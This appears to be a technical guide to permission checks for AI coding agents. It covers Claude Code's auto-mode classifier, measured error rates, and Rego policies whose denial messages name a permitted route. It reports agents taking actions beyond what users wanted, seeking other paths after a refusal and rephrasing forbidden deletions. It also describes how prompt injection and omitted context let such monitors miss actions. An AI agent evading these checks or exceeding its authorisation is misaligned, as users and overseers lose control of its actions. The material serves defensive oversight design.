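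1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules. It sets aside allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one for every `python` command.
2. It allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the tools' output, so malicious instructions in a file or web page can't reach it directly. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

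By default, the classifier blocks actions such as force-pushes and downloaded scripts but allows ordinary pushes to any branch of the current repository, with some exceptions for deployment branches. So a team that wants to keep agents off `main` still needs a rule. The classifier will also enforce a user's instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", but the restriction can disappear if Claude Code later shortens the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

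#### How often the classifier is wrong

In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. An earlier version let through 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

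An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found many more errors of this kind. They ran three agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the task, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. Claude Code's classifier also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions.

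The two sets of results differ mainly because the tests used different kinds of commands. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. In 132 of the 143 cases that Yang and colleagues collected, the action broke a restriction, such as staying within the user's own files, that no judge could have known about because it appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

Stating the restriction helped far more than using a stronger model. Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying, for example, that the agent could delete only development files that belonged to a particular user and project. They then had each product judge the same actions again:

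| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences in the request, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. A restriction this precise could also be a Rego rule if the hook can look up who owns a file.

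### Rules, models and people compared

| | Rules | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | under a millisecond | about 46 ms for the local model in CARE's tests | about 8 seconds per prompt in Yan's study |
| Consistency | the same input gets the same verdict | Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds | refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17 to 5 percent as sessions went on |
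| Explanation | the rule that matched | a category or a written reason | a comment, if the person writes one |
| Manipulation | an attacker can look for a form that the rules miss | text that the model reads can sway it | a misleading description or a flood of prompts can work |

Models vary widely in speed, and the model judge in ShellPlan's tests added about six seconds to a typical task. Consistency helps little when a rule is wrong, because the rule will give the same wrong verdict every time. A team can trace a rule's verdict to a particular line, whereas a model's written reason may not accurately explain how it reached its verdict.

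Claude Code's manual approval prompt shows a person the agent's own description of the command, which a prompt injection could influence. Anthropic withholds that description and the agent's other explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own action. But this leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent cancels a job by number, for instance, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a query or the agent made it up.

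Rules should settle whatever a team can state precisely, and neither a model nor a tired user should be able to override a rule's denial. A model is better suited to judging whether an action fits the user's request. People should review only actions whose consequences justify interrupting them, such as changes to production systems, for which Anthropic still recommends human review. People also seem to give larger decisions more attention, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

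In Claude Code's auto mode, a Rego hook could make this division by returning `"ask"` for a short list of actions and no decision for everything else. Claude Code still prompts the user when a hook returns `"ask"`, and commands without a decision can go to the classifier. With other agents, a team may have to supply its own model or use a tool such as Cupcake, which has an optional model judge.

### Refusals that name a permitted route

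An agent usually keeps working after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. The text of the refusal can influence which path they try.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 models on 89 terminal tasks under operating-system restrictions that the agents met only as ordinary errors, without explanation. Under the strictest settings, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, because agents kept trying instead of stopping early. The study had no comparison group that received explanations, and the restrictions made seven tasks impossible, so it can't show how much an explanation would have helped.

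Claude Code's auto mode returns a reason with each refusal and tells the agent to find a safer approach and not work around the block. In Manual mode, a user can also explain a refusal by adding a comment to "No". Anthropic says Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues, whereas a plain "No" normally ends the turn.

In Rego, the reason is the message in the `deny` set. The earlier policy tells an agent on `main` to commit to a branch of its own, but doesn't explain how. This version does, and a second rule permits the command it suggests:

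```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    cmd.program == "git"
    "commit" in cmd.args
    input.branch == "main"
    msg := concat(" ", [
        "Commit to a branch of your own, not to main.",
        "First run this as a separate command:",
        "git switch -c agent/your-topic",
    ])
}

permitted(cmd) if {
    plain(cmd)
    cmd.program == "git"
    count(cmd.args) == 3
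    cmd.args[0] == "switch"
    cmd.args[1] == "-c"
    startswith(cmd.args[2], "agent/")
}
```

Without the second rule, an agent that followed the advice would immediately trigger a prompt. The message specifies a separate command because the hook reads the branch before the line runs, so OPA would refuse a line that switched branches and then committed.

A denial message that only quotes the forbidden text, such as "rm -rf is not allowed", can lead the agent to write the same deletion in another form. A better message, such as "Keep the build folder; run `npm run build` to refresh it", gives the rule's purpose and a useful alternative. An agent influenced by a prompt injection may ignore such advice, so repeated refusals need a limit. Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.
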